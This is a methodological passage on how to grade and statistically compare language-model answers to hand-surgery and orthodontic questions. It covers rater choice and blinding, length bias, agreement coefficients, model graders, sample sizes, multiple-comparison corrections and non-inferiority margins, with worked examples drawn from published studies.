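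None of NOHARM's ten specialties is surgical or dental, so its rates cannot be applied to hand surgery or orthodontics. The omissions that matter in these two fields also differ. If a referral for a torn tendon is missed, the patient can lose the use of a fingertip within two weeks, whereas an orthodontist can usually correct a missed detail in a plan for braces at the next visit.

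## Who grades, and how far graders agree

With most scales and rubrics, a person makes the final judgement, and the choice of person can change the score. In the orthodontic studies listed in *Generative Artificial Intelligence-driven orthodontic education practices*, two to five specialists usually grade the answers. A few studies also ask residents, students or patients. In others the researchers grade the answers themselves, as Bhamra and Jathanna did. Outside raters are preferable because researchers know which result they expect and may have seen the answers before.

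### Specialists, students and patients

Kurt Demirsoy, Buyuk and Bicer (2024), in *How reliable is the artificial intelligence product large language model ChatGPT*, had adults who wanted orthodontic treatment, final-year dental students and orthodontists rate the same four ChatGPT-4 answers. The answers covered clear aligners, lingual braces (fixed behind the teeth), less visible "aesthetic" braces and disorders of the jaw joint. The team planned for 35 people in each of the three groups, but the tables show 30.

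| Topic | DISCERN (15–75): patients | Students | Orthodontists | GQS (1–5): patients | Students | Orthodontists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aligners | 57.2 | 51.7 | 47.4 | 4.27 | 3.43 | 3.67 |
| Lingual braces | 58.5 | 51.5 | 47.8 | 4.40 | 3.53 | 3.63 |
| Aesthetic braces | 58.3 | 52.4 | 47.7 | 4.17 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Jaw-joint disorders | 57.8 | 49.6 | 45.9 | 4.27 | 3.53 | 3.43 |

Patients gave the highest marks throughout. On DISCERN, students gave the second-highest marks and orthodontists the lowest, but on the GQS those two groups gave similar marks and their order varied by topic. The three groups did not differ significantly on the last DISCERN question, an overall rating of the text.

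Patients probably gave higher marks because they could not tell what was missing. For example, one DISCERN question is whether a text describes the risks of each treatment, and an orthodontist knows which risks the text left out. Patients are still the best judges of whether they understand an answer and could act on it, so a team can ask patients about clarity and specialists about accuracy, and report the two scores separately.

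The patients gave GQS scores 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than the orthodontists did. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan found a difference of only 0.2 points between the free versions of Gemini and ChatGPT, so the choice of raters can matter more than the choice of system. In a 2024 study by Vassis, patients also judged AI-written text more favourably than experts did. Nearly 80% of patients preferred it to a university's standard leaflet on the side effects of braces, while three experts rated it "neither deficient nor satisfactory".

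Training may also affect ratings, but the evidence is limited. In a 2024 study by Arslan, an orthodontist and a resident gave significantly different ratings, but with only one of each, the difference could be due to either training or personal habit.

Combining several raters' marks makes a score steadier but can hide disagreement. *Assessing the reliability of ChatGPT*, a 2023 study of clear aligners and other orthodontic topics, used the median of five raters' marks, called a "crowd score". If five raters give 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, the median is 5, although two of them saw a serious problem. The study reports that 71.6% of 225 answers were very good, but ChatGPT answered only 45 questions, so 225 must be the number of ratings, five per answer.

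### Hiding who wrote the answer

Blinding works only if raters cannot recognise the author from the text. Chat systems often write long answers with headings and bullet points, open with sympathy and close with advice to see a professional. Busy clinicians tend to write a few plain sentences. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and the AI's 1,471, so raters could have told most of them apart by length.

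A rater who recognises the author may mark an answer up or down for that reason. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked Rwandan clinicians to rate answers to health workers' questions. The odds of a higher rating were 2.65 times as high for answers by other clinicians as for answers by language models. Williams and colleagues call this a bias, but local clinicians may have written better advice for local conditions.

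A team can test its blinding by asking raters to guess who wrote each answer. Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, showed each of three orthodontists 30 answers they had already scored and asked which of three models had written them. They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time. Ozcan and Allaf compare this with a chance level of 33% and conclude that the blinding held, but some recognition remains possible. All three orthodontists scored above 33%, the true chance level was lower because they could also answer "unsure", and they made only 90 guesses in all.

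### Longer answers

Length is one of the easiest features to recognise, and it can affect the score directly. In May 2026 Ozcan and Allaf sent 60 invented messages from orthodontic patients to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the English versions, Gemini averaged 4.04 out of 5 and the other two about 3.85, but Gemini's answers were about twice as long (547 words, against 265 for Claude and 288 for GPT-4o). After statistical adjustment for length, Gemini scored lowest, at 3.87, against 3.94 for Claude and 3.93 for GPT-4o.

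Adjusting for length may overcorrect. A longer answer can score higher because it covers more of what the patient needs, and the adjustment removes that advantage along with any undeserved one. Only an experiment can separate the two. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* randomly assigned 458 raters to either short reviews of scientific papers or the same reviews padded with text that added nothing useful. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the short ones 3.73. Clinicians grading medical answers may well respond to padding in the same way.

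Clinical studies disagree on whether longer answers get higher grades. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, which graded answers about hip replacement, answers with twice as many words had about 16 times the odds of a higher accuracy rating. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, longer answers got slightly lower marks for completeness and quality, and length was unrelated to accuracy. The spine answers averaged 294 to 462 words, while two of the systems in the hip study averaged 62 and 78. Extra words may have added missing facts to the short answers but only repetition to the long ones.

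Patients can find an answer too long and still prefer it. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, a study of weight-loss surgery, patients rated length on a scale where 3 was ideal. Physicians' answers averaged 2.4 and the model's 3.4, yet patients rated the model's answers higher for completeness (4.5 against 3.4).

A common format removes many of the clues that show graders whether an answer came from an AI system or a clinician. The team can ask both for 150 to 200 words in the same structure, such as a first choice, the reasons and the warning signs. It can delete headings, bold type and phrases such as "as an AI", and have someone check that the editing did not change the advice.

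The length limit belongs in the prompt, because a technical cap can cut answers off. Ozcan and Allaf capped every model at 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), and 48 of Gemini's 60 Turkish answers ended unfinished. The cause is uncertain, but they later gave another Gemini model a cap of 4,096 tokens and had no such problem.

Putting answers into a common format also has a drawback, since patients at home receive the long, formatted originals. A study of what patients see should have a separate group of raters grade the original answers too.

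### Agreement beyond chance

Surgeons agreed poorly in the Swiss survey of ChatGPT-4o (ICC of 0.11 to 0.25) and in the study by Gorgos and colleagues (AC2 of 0.29). ICC and AC2 are calculated differently, and the choice between them can change how good the agreement looks.

Cohen's kappa suits two raters who sort answers into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

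Suppose two hand surgeons each accept 90 of 100 answers as safe and give the same verdict on 86:

| | Surgeon B accepts | Surgeon B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Surgeon A accepts** | 83 | 7 |
| **Surgeon A rejects** | 7 | 3 |

If the surgeons judged at random but kept their acceptance rates, they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. If each had accepted 50 answers and they had still agreed on 86, kappa would be 0.72.

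Kappa is low here because the surgeons rarely rejected the same answers. Of the 17 answers that at least one surgeon rejected, both rejected only three. Those 17 matter more for a study of safety than the 83 that both accepted.

Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, chance agreement is twice the average acceptance rate times the average rejection rate, here 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The coefficient is then (0.86 − 0.18) ÷ (1 − 0.18), or 0.83. AC2 extends this to ordered scales, where a 4 and a 5 count as partial agreement. Researchers use these coefficients when nearly all ratings fall into one or two categories, because kappa can then be low even when raw agreement is high. But 0.83 would falsely reassure a reader who wants to know whether surgeons recognise the same dangerous answers. Printing the table of counts avoids this by showing how often they rejected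 the same answers.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, alpha is 0.23, almost the same as kappa. It works with any number of raters, with ordered scales and with missing ratings. Williams and colleagues chose it because each clinician had rated only some of the answers.

For numerical scores, such as averages over several items, studies usually report the intraclass correlation coefficient. In ICC(2,1), the 2 means that every rater scores every answer and that the raters stand for a larger pool of possible raters. The 1 means that the result describes a single rater:

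ICC(2,1) = (MSA − MSE) ÷ [MSA + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSR − MSE) ÷ n]

Here n is the number of answers and k is the number of raters. MSA (the mean square for answers) measures how much the answers' average scores differ, MSR measures how much the raters differ in strictness, and MSE measures the remaining variation. The coefficient is high when most of the variation comes from the answers.

ICC(2,k) measures the reliability of the average of k raters' scores. It is higher than ICC(2,1), which measures the reliability of a single rater's scores, whenever ICC(2,1) is between 0 and 1. With three raters, an ICC(2,1) of 0.79 corresponds to an ICC(2,k) of 0.92, so readers need to know which one a paper reports.

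The ICC also falls when the answers hardly differ. In Ozcan and Allaf's study, it was 0.03 for accuracy and 0.01 for safety, even for the average of three raters, although any two raters were within one point of each other on 90% to 99% of the answers. Ozcan and Allaf attribute the low ICCs to the marks being so similar, with about nine in ten being 4 or 5. That is a fair explanation, but this similarity also makes agreement within one point almost automatic. One rater gave three answers the lowest mark for safety while the other two gave them 4 or 5, and we cannot tell from the coefficients who was right.

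### Why correlation is not enough

Two raters can have a perfect correlation and never give the same mark:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The correlation is 1 because B's marks rise and fall exactly with A's. If 4 is the pass mark, though, A passes four answers and B passes none. The ICC(2,1) reflects this difference in strictness. The mean squares are 1.4 for answers, 10 for raters and 0 for error, so the coefficient is 1.4 ÷ (1.4 + 2 × 10 ÷ 5), or 0.26.

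Consistent differences in strictness between raters have little effect on how the systems rank, provided every rater scores every answer. They matter when the study uses a pass mark or when different raters score different systems.

*Beyond the Individual* (2026) uses correlation to justify grading with a language model. On one of the paper's two datasets, the model's scores for clinical notes correlated with physicians' scores at 0.66 to 0.86. This shows that the model and the physicians ordered the notes similarly, but not that a 4 from the model means the same as a 4 from a physician.

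Researchers sometimes remove differences in strictness by shifting each rater's marks to a common average. Ozcan and Allaf did this after a trial round in which their raters' averages ranged from 3.31 to 4.17. The shift raised the average ICC from 0.23 to 0.38, but the higher figure leaves out the raters' disagreement over strictness. Ozcan and Allaf report results with and without the shift, as anyone who makes this correction should.

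### A replaced rater

Allaf, Özcan and Özuğur (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Orthodontic Patient Communication*, show how much a single rater can change the agreement figure. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.3 to explain open bite, deep bite and crossbite in Turkish. Each model wrote as an orthodontist, a general dentist or an experienced patient, for a healthcare worker, an engineer or an adult without technical education, which gave 135 answers in total.

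Three orthodontists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on seven items, without knowing which model had written it. Five of the items made up the overall score. Claude had the highest median (3.40) and Gemini the lowest (3.00), but no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Scores varied slightly more with the intended reader than with the model, and answers written for an engineer scored lowest.

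One of the three original raters ranked the answers in an order unrelated to the other raters' (correlations between −0.05 and 0.01). The team dropped that rater's scores and recruited a replacement, who first practised on about 20 answers with agreed reference scores. The ICC(2,1) was 0.79 with the final three raters and 0.29 with the excluded rater's scores kept in.

Allaf and colleagues argue that a correlation near zero suggests that a rater read the rubric differently. They had agreed beforehand to replace any rater whose scores showed essentially no association with the others', but they set no numerical limit. They decided to replace the rater before comparing the models. When they repeated the analysis with the excluded rater, Claude still came first and the engineer's answers still scored lowest.

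This is more openness than most studies offer, and it makes the cautious main findings credible. But the 0.79 comes from raters the team had partly selected for agreeing. The replacement's scores correlated at 0.88 and 0.92 with the two original raters' scores, which correlated with each other at only 0.72. That would make sense if the practice round taught the replacement the team's shared standard.

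Another group of orthodontists could easily include someone like the excluded rater, so agreement among orthodontists in general is probably lower than 0.79. The abstract gives only this figure and does not mention the replacement.

The team could have asked the excluded rater to score some answers again. Very different marks the second time would suggest carelessness, while similar marks would suggest a difference of opinion, which belongs in the results.

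Agreement also varied by item, even among the final three raters, which the single figure for the overall score does not show. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for terminology, 0.78 for empathy, 0.68 for clarity and 0.65 for how clearly the answer set out the next steps. It was lowest for clinical accuracy, at 0.53 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.66), and nearly as low for two other items. The orthodontists agreed well on whether the wording suited the reader but much less on whether the content was right.

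In *Examiner stratification reveals clinically relevant variability in large language model answers* (Alqahtani, Algarni and colleagues, 2026), four examiners scored three systems' answers to 50 questions about root canal treatment without practising the scoring together first. Their ICC was close to zero. The team kept all four examiners and analysed each one's scores separately. All four rated ChatGPT (GPT-4o) lowest, but only two rated Gemini 3 Flash significantly above Claude Sonnet 4.5.

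This shows which result depends on the examiner. Answer length may still have influenced all four, because Gemini wrote the longest answers and ChatGPT the shortest.

### Models as graders

Specialists are slow and expensive graders, so some teams use a language model instead. Williams and colleagues paid about $9.17 per answer for clinicians' ratings and about $0.12 for the most expensive model's.

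Shen, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Oral Health Consultations*, tested this "AI-as-a-Judge" approach in dentistry. They put nine general questions, such as how to clean a baby's mouth, to six chat systems in Chinese, twice each. Two of the authors, both experienced clinicians, scored the 108 answers on five-point scales without knowing which system had written them. Three other models, GLM-4.7, Tencent HY 2.0 and Baichuan-M3, scored the same answers. The abstract reports the agreement between averaged scores, and the agreement between single raters was lower:

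| Compared | Single rater, ICC(2,1) | Average, ICC(2,k) |
|---|---|---|
| The two clinicians | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| The three models | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Clinicians' average and models' average | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The models gave scores that were on average 0.39 points lower than the clinicians' scores, and about 95% of the differences fell between −1.69 and +0.91. The models could therefore give an answer that the clinicians rated 4 a score from about 2.3 to 4.9. Shen and colleagues conclude that these graders cannot replace clinicians.

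That conclusion covers only these three models, used in this way. The clinicians had practised applying the scale together, while the models had only the written criteria. The study's ranking of the six chat systems also appears to include the model graders' scores, which the study reports are unreliable. The paper dates the answers to October 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 3, so either the date or the model name is wrong.

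Williams and colleagues gave their model graders four worked examples and still found limited agreement with clinicians. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best of the five models, matched the clinicians on 4 of 11 criteria. GPT-5 graded much more harshly than the clinicians, and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more leniently. Combining the models' scores raised the matches to 5 of 11 at best, even though the team had chosen the weights to fit those same clinicians' scores. None of the models found any demographic bias in the answers, although the clinicians sometimes did.

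Three of the five models also favoured long answers far more than the clinicians did, despite an instruction to ignore length. For each standard step in length, the odds of a higher rating rose 3.4-fold when Gemini graded and 1.2-fold when the clinicians did.

Models grade better against narrow yes-or-no criteria such as those in HealthBench. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1's verdicts on these criteria with physicians' and found an F1 score of 0.707, close to the 0.709 OpenAI reported. F1 accounts for both missed and false verdicts, and a perfect score is 1. In *MeditronFO*, the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 on the same material, while individual physicians scored 0.672 against one another. The models thus agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, though agreement was far from perfect in both cases.

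Agreement was even higher in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), where GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95% of 3,864 specific rubric items. That figure is not corrected for chance, and all the graded answers came from one model.

The difference between the studies suggests that model graders need specific criteria, such as "mentions a visit to a surgeon within four days", more than a scale for overall quality. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites supporting evidence from a study by Kim, in which rubrics written for each case worked better than general ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between model graders and experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely by task, rubric and model.

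Model graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician on a sample of 50 answers. Counting a two-to-two split as acceptable did not bring the panel's grades closer to the clinicians'. Requiring all four to approve seemed to work better, but the sample was too small to be sure.

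Model graders may also favour answers from their own model family. In the study by Williams and colleagues, Gemini's odds of giving a higher rating were 1.66 times as high for answers from its own family. A team should therefore choose a grader from a company whose systems it is not testing. It can also let the grader answer "cannot judge" and pass those cases to a specialist, although *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) cautions that models may not recognise when they lack the basis for a judgement.

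*AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a model grader against physicians separately for each criterion. For hand surgery or orthodontics, specialists would grade a sample of the answers. The sample needs enough dangerous answers to test whether the model grader catches them. Otherwise a grader that approves every answer would look accurate, as the rule "never operate" did on the Melbourne patients.

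## How many cases are needed and how to analyse them

After grading, the team has to estimate how much the scores would change with other patients. That depends mainly on the number of cases, which is easy to overcount.

### What counts as one case

A model's score depends on which cases the team chose, how the model happened to answer on each run, and who graded the answers. Adding runs or raters does not make up for having few cases.

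Pressman and colleagues submitted 68 vignettes of hand injuries twice and counted 136 answers, of which Gemini graded 96 fully correctly (70.6%). The usual 95% confidence interval for a share p of n independent observations is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

| What counts as one observation | n | Margin | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 136 | ±7.7 points | 63% to 78% |
| Each vignette | 68 | ±10.8 points | 60% to 81% |

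The first interval is too narrow, because the second answer to a vignette mostly repeated the first. Gemini changed its grade for only six of the 68 vignettes. The other interval is slightly too wide, because it treats the second run as adding no information. The sound method is to average the two answers to each vignette and calculate the interval from the 68 averages. Based on the published counts, the margin is between ±10.2 and ±10.8 points, depending on how many of the six changes were to or from a fully correct grade. Gemini's lead over ChatGPT in grading was large enough to hold after this correction, but smaller differences often are not.

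Treating repeated measurements of the same patient as independent observations is a well-known mistake in medical statistics. Altman and Bland (1997), in *Units of analysis*, give the example of measuring blood pressure in both arms of 30 patients and claiming 60 observations. They cite a trial of two arthritis drugs with a p-value of 0.00000001, calculated from 3,944 observations on 58 patients. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in tests of language models. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error, and so the confidence interval, was three times as large as when every question was treated as independent.

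Repeated runs are still useful. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

variance = (variance between cases + variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

Here K is the number of runs per case. More runs shrink only the second part, while more cases shrink both. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering a case correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs per case cut the variance by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half. Unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds, which leaves the interval 58% as wide as with a single run. Four times as many cases would halve the width.

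Repeated runs can matter more when two systems answer the same cases, because many cases are hard for both and that shared variance cancels out in the comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, in these paired comparisons, variation between runs was usually larger than variation between questions. Much of that evidence comes from programming and mathematics. Repeating runs would help much less for a system that makes the same mistake every time, as Mistral did with the hand fractures.

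### Two systems on the same cases

For yes-or-no results, such as whether the advice matched the panel, the team can use McNemar's test, which counts only the discordant cases (one system right, the other wrong). If system A alone was right in b cases and system B alone in c, the test statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The manual page for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics program, also gives the sample size, following a 1987 paper by Connor. For 80% power, meaning that four out of five such studies would detect the difference if it exists, the formula is

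n = [1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²)]² ÷ d²

where d is the difference in accuracy and D the share of discordant cases. Suppose the team wants to detect a 10-point difference and expects 20% of cases to be discordant, with A alone right in 15% and B alone right in 5%. Then √0.20 is 0.447 and √(0.20 − 0.01) is 0.436, so

n = (1.96 × 0.447 + 0.84 × 0.436)² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 155 cases

The number depends heavily on both inputs:

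| Difference to detect | 20% discordant | 30% discordant | 40% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 626 | 940 | 1,254 |
| 10 points | 155 | 234 | 312 |
| 20 points | 37 | 57 | 77 |

Few teams know in advance what share of cases will be discordant, meaning that only one of the two systems gets them right. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the limits on this share for two diagnostic tests. The share can't be smaller than the difference in accuracy, and it reaches its upper limit when the two tests' errors are unrelated. For systems that are right 75% and 85% of the time, the range is 10% to 32.5%. Planning for the upper limit would take 253 cases, about as many as each system would need if the two were tested on different cases. Using the same cases for both systems therefore reduces the number each one needs only if they tend to get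 the same cases wrong.

Most of the hand-surgery studies used between 3 and 68 cases. With 20% discordant cases, their chances of detecting a true 10-point difference would be:

| Cases | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 30 | 23% |
| 68 | 45% |
| 155 | 80% |

Three cases cannot produce a significant result in this test. Even if one system got all three right and the other got all three wrong, the statistic would be 3, which is too low. Having 52 surgeons and residents rate ChatGPT-4o's three answers does not help, because the ratings still cover only three patients. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* used 1,766 examination questions in oral surgery, and its intervals are about ±2 points. Writing and grading that many treatment cases would be impractical, but several clinics working together could manage 155.

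A pilot study can supply the inputs for a sample-size calculation, provided the team uses them consistently. In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a 30-case pilot to plan a comparison of four models on intensive-care patients. They assumed an 18-point difference and calculated that they needed 156 patients. But in the pilot, the specialised model alone was right in seven cases and GPT-5.1 alone in four, a difference of three cases in 30, or 10 points. With that difference and their own significance threshold, the sample-size formula gives about 440 patients. They enrolled 184, and the specialised model's lead was 4.9 points.

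The version of the test also matters when there are few discordant cases. If one system alone is right in nine cases and the other alone in two, the standard test gives p = 0.035, the exact version 0.065, and the mid-p version, a compromise, 0.039. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends the standard or mid-p version because the exact one misses more real differences. The team should choose the version before seeing the data.

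### Several comparisons at once

At the 5% level, a test of two equally good systems gives a false alarm one time in 20. Comparing every pair of four systems takes six tests, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). They are not quite independent because each system appears in three of them, but the chance is still well above 5%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so six tests need p below 0.05 ÷ 6, or 0.0083. Makrygiannakis and colleagues compared four systems on ten orthodontic questions and used the uncorrected threshold of 0.05. Their six p-values appear below with the thresholds of two less strict corrections:

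| Pair | p-value | Holm–Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 | 0.011 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 and Bing | 0.017 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Bard and Bing | 0.029 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| ChatGPT-4 and Bing | 0.073 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard | 0.454 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| ChatGPT-4 and Bard | 0.984 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The Holm–Bonferroni method starts with the smallest p-value, relaxes the threshold each time a p-value passes, and stops at the first one that fails, which here is the first row. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows more false alarms but limits their expected share among the significant results. Even with this method, the second p-value narrowly misses its threshold. So none of the three differences that the paper reports as significant remains significant under any of the corrections.

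The four systems probably differed, since an overall test gave p = 0.004, but ten questions were too few to establish which pairs differed.

Correction also raises the number of cases needed, from 155 in the worked example to 240 at a threshold of 0.0083. A team can avoid much of this increase by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the rest as exploratory. It can't run all six tests and correct only for the ones it reports. *evalci* (2026), a free software package for comparing language models, prevents this by applying the correction to every pair.

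Testing several outcomes causes the same problem as comparing several systems. The study of three chat systems' answers about spine surgery corrected for six groups of outcomes, and only the differences in quality and completeness remained significant.

### When a study finds no difference

A non-significant result can mean that two systems are equally good or that the study was too small to detect a difference between them. A recent example comes from microsurgery, which hand surgeons also practise. In a free-flap operation, the surgeon moves a piece of tissue to another part of the body and reconnects its blood vessels. If a vessel clots, the surgeon has to reopen the wound quickly or the tissue dies.

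In *Artificial intelligence-based decision support in simulated free flap Re-exploration*, Holm, Berner and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases of failing flaps in the head and neck, 15 set during the operation and 15 after it. On 15 December 2025 they submitted the cases to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Copilot. Four microsurgeons rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written them. On the cases set during the operation, the three systems' ratings for clinical accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.68).

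That p-value comes from 15 cases. Copilot averaged 4.85, ChatGPT 4.67 and Gemini 4.47. If Copilot's and Gemini's scores are treated as independent, the published standard deviations give a confidence interval of about −0.2 to +1.0 points for Copilot's lead. The data are therefore consistent with both no difference and a full-point lead on the five-point scale.

The averages may also hide a bad answer, which would matter more than the average to a patient with a clotted vessel. Gemini's accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 1.03, but the table gives their range as 4.25 to 5.00, which is too narrow for that standard deviation. On another item, Gemini's average is below the lowest score in its printed range. Most likely, the ranges leave out the extreme scores and the surgeons gave at least one of Gemini's answers a very low mark.

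Holm and colleagues point out that nearly all scores were close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference to show, and they do not claim that the systems are equivalent. They ran 12 overall tests (five rated items and potential harm, each during and after surgery) but corrected for multiple comparisons only within each item. Gemini's advantage in management advice after surgery (4.87, against 4.40 for ChatGPT and 4.17 for Copilot, p < 0.001) would remain significant after a correction for all 12 tests, but the difference in potentially harmful answers after surgery (p = 0.012) would not. The test for that difference also treated 45 answers to 15 cases as independent. Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to three or more systems, would have matched the answers to each case.

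Unlike Holm and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues treat a non-significant difference as evidence of similarity. In the intensive-care study, they call the specialised model "comparable" to GPT-5.1, which it beat by 4.9 points. If the two models disagreed as often as in the pilot, the confidence interval for that lead runs from about −4 to +14 points. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that needed 1,800 patients by its own sample-size calculation but enrolled 100. The researchers declared the treatments equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed a difference of 20 points in the cure rate.

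### Showing that a system is no worse

To show that a system is about as good as clinicians, a team needs a non-inferiority margin. This is the largest shortfall it would accept, and it has to fix the number before collecting data. The system is non-inferior if the whole confidence interval for its difference from the clinicians lies above minus the margin. With a margin of 10 points, possible results look like this:

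| Interval for system minus clinicians | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −4 to +8 points | Non-inferior |
| −9 to −1 points | Non-inferior, though significantly worse |
| −16 to +6 points | Undecided, though not significantly different |
| −22 to −12 points | Inferior |

The second row shows why the choice of margin matters. A generous margin can turn a system that is clearly worse into a success.

Suppose orthodontists deciding whether to remove teeth match a panel in 80% of cases, and the rule "never extract" matches it in 60%. The orthodontists' judgement then adds 20 points. With a non-inferiority margin of 25 points, the rule itself would pass as non-inferior in a large enough study. Even a margin of 10 points would allow the loss of half of what the orthodontists add, so it is about the largest that anyone could defend.

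A margin of 5 points means accepting up to five more wrong decisions per 100 patients. Orthodontists and patients can judge whether a benefit such as quicker advice in a town without a specialist is worth that. Needless extractions should have their own, smaller margin, applied to the patients who should keep their teeth, while missed extractions could have a wider one.

A smaller non-inferiority margin requires more cases. If the system and the clinicians are truly equal and 20% of cases are discordant, 80% power requires 157 cases for a margin of 10 points and 628 for a margin of 5 points. With 30 cases, the confidence interval for the difference is about ±16 points even if the two scores are identical. A small study therefore can't show non-inferiority at any sensible margin, and its report should give the interval without claiming equivalence.

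### Serious errors that did not occur

Suppose a system gives no dangerous advice in 60 cases. If its true rate of dangerous advice is r, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that still fits the result:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an event occurs in none of 60 cases, its true rate could still be as high as 4.9%, the exact upper 95% confidence limit. The rule of three, which Hanley described in 1983, approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases, which gives 5% here. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had reported a catastrophic injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit for the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

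| Cases without a serious error | Highest rate that still fits |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

In the study of diet advice during orthodontic treatment, ChatGPT Plus gave no harmful answers to 40 questions and the free version of Gemini gave two (5%). Finding no harmful answers in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, so this result does not establish that ChatGPT Plus was safer than Gemini.

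Only cases in which an error could happen count towards the sample size for that error. If five of the 60 patients have a torn finger tendon and the system recognises all five, the rate at which it misses torn tendons could still be as high as 45%. Running the same 20 cases three times does not give a sample of 60.

The rule also assumes that the raters notice every error. If they catch only 60% of the dangerous answers, finding none in 60 cases is consistent with a true rate of up to 8%. The same applies to AI graders. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a method by Feng and colleagues that accounts for an AI grader's errors when certifying a low failure rate.

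### When averages are not enough

If every rater has scored every answer, a team can average the scores for each case and system and compare the averages with a paired test. Altman and Bland recommend this kind of summary as the simplest approach. It breaks down when different raters have scored different answers, when ratings are missing, or when the team wants a result that holds for other raters as well as other cases. A mixed-effects model handles these situations. It describes each score as a sum:

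score = μ + system + case + rater + (system × case) + error

The fixed effects are μ, which is the overall average, and the system effect, which is what the team wants to know. The model estimates one system effect for each system. The other terms are random effects. The model treats the cases and raters as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies.

Suppose the overall average is 3.5 and Gemini's effect is +0.3. The case is hard (−0.6), the rater is strict (−0.4), Gemini does unusually badly on this case (−0.3), and the remaining chance variation is +0.5. The score is then 3.0. For yes-or-no results, the same kind of sum, without the chance variation, predicts the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.

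The system × case term is easy to forget, and it matters most when there are several runs. If Gemini misreads a scaphoid fracture in all ten runs, the ten answers share one misreading, but without the term the analysis would count them as ten separate pieces of evidence against Gemini. Some studies also need a system × rater term. In the root-canal study, two of the four examiners rated Gemini significantly above Claude and the other two did not. A general difference in strictness between examiners can't explain that.

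The same reasoning helps a team decide how to use its raters' time. If one system receives 156 ratings on a five-point scale, and we assume variances of 0.36 between cases, 0.16 between raters and 0.64 for everything else, the variance of the average rating is 0.36 ÷ number of cases + 0.16 ÷ number of raters + 0.64 ÷ 156.

| Design | Margin of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 cases, 52 raters | ±0.70 |
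| 52 cases, 3 raters | ±0.50 |
| 26 cases, 6 raters | ±0.41 |
| The same ratings treated as 156 independent observations | ±0.17 |

The variances are invented, but the pattern is general. The best design spreads the work over both cases and raters, and the naive calculation makes every design look far more precise than it is. When comparing two systems, adding cases becomes more useful than adding raters, because a strict rater lowers both systems' scores alike.

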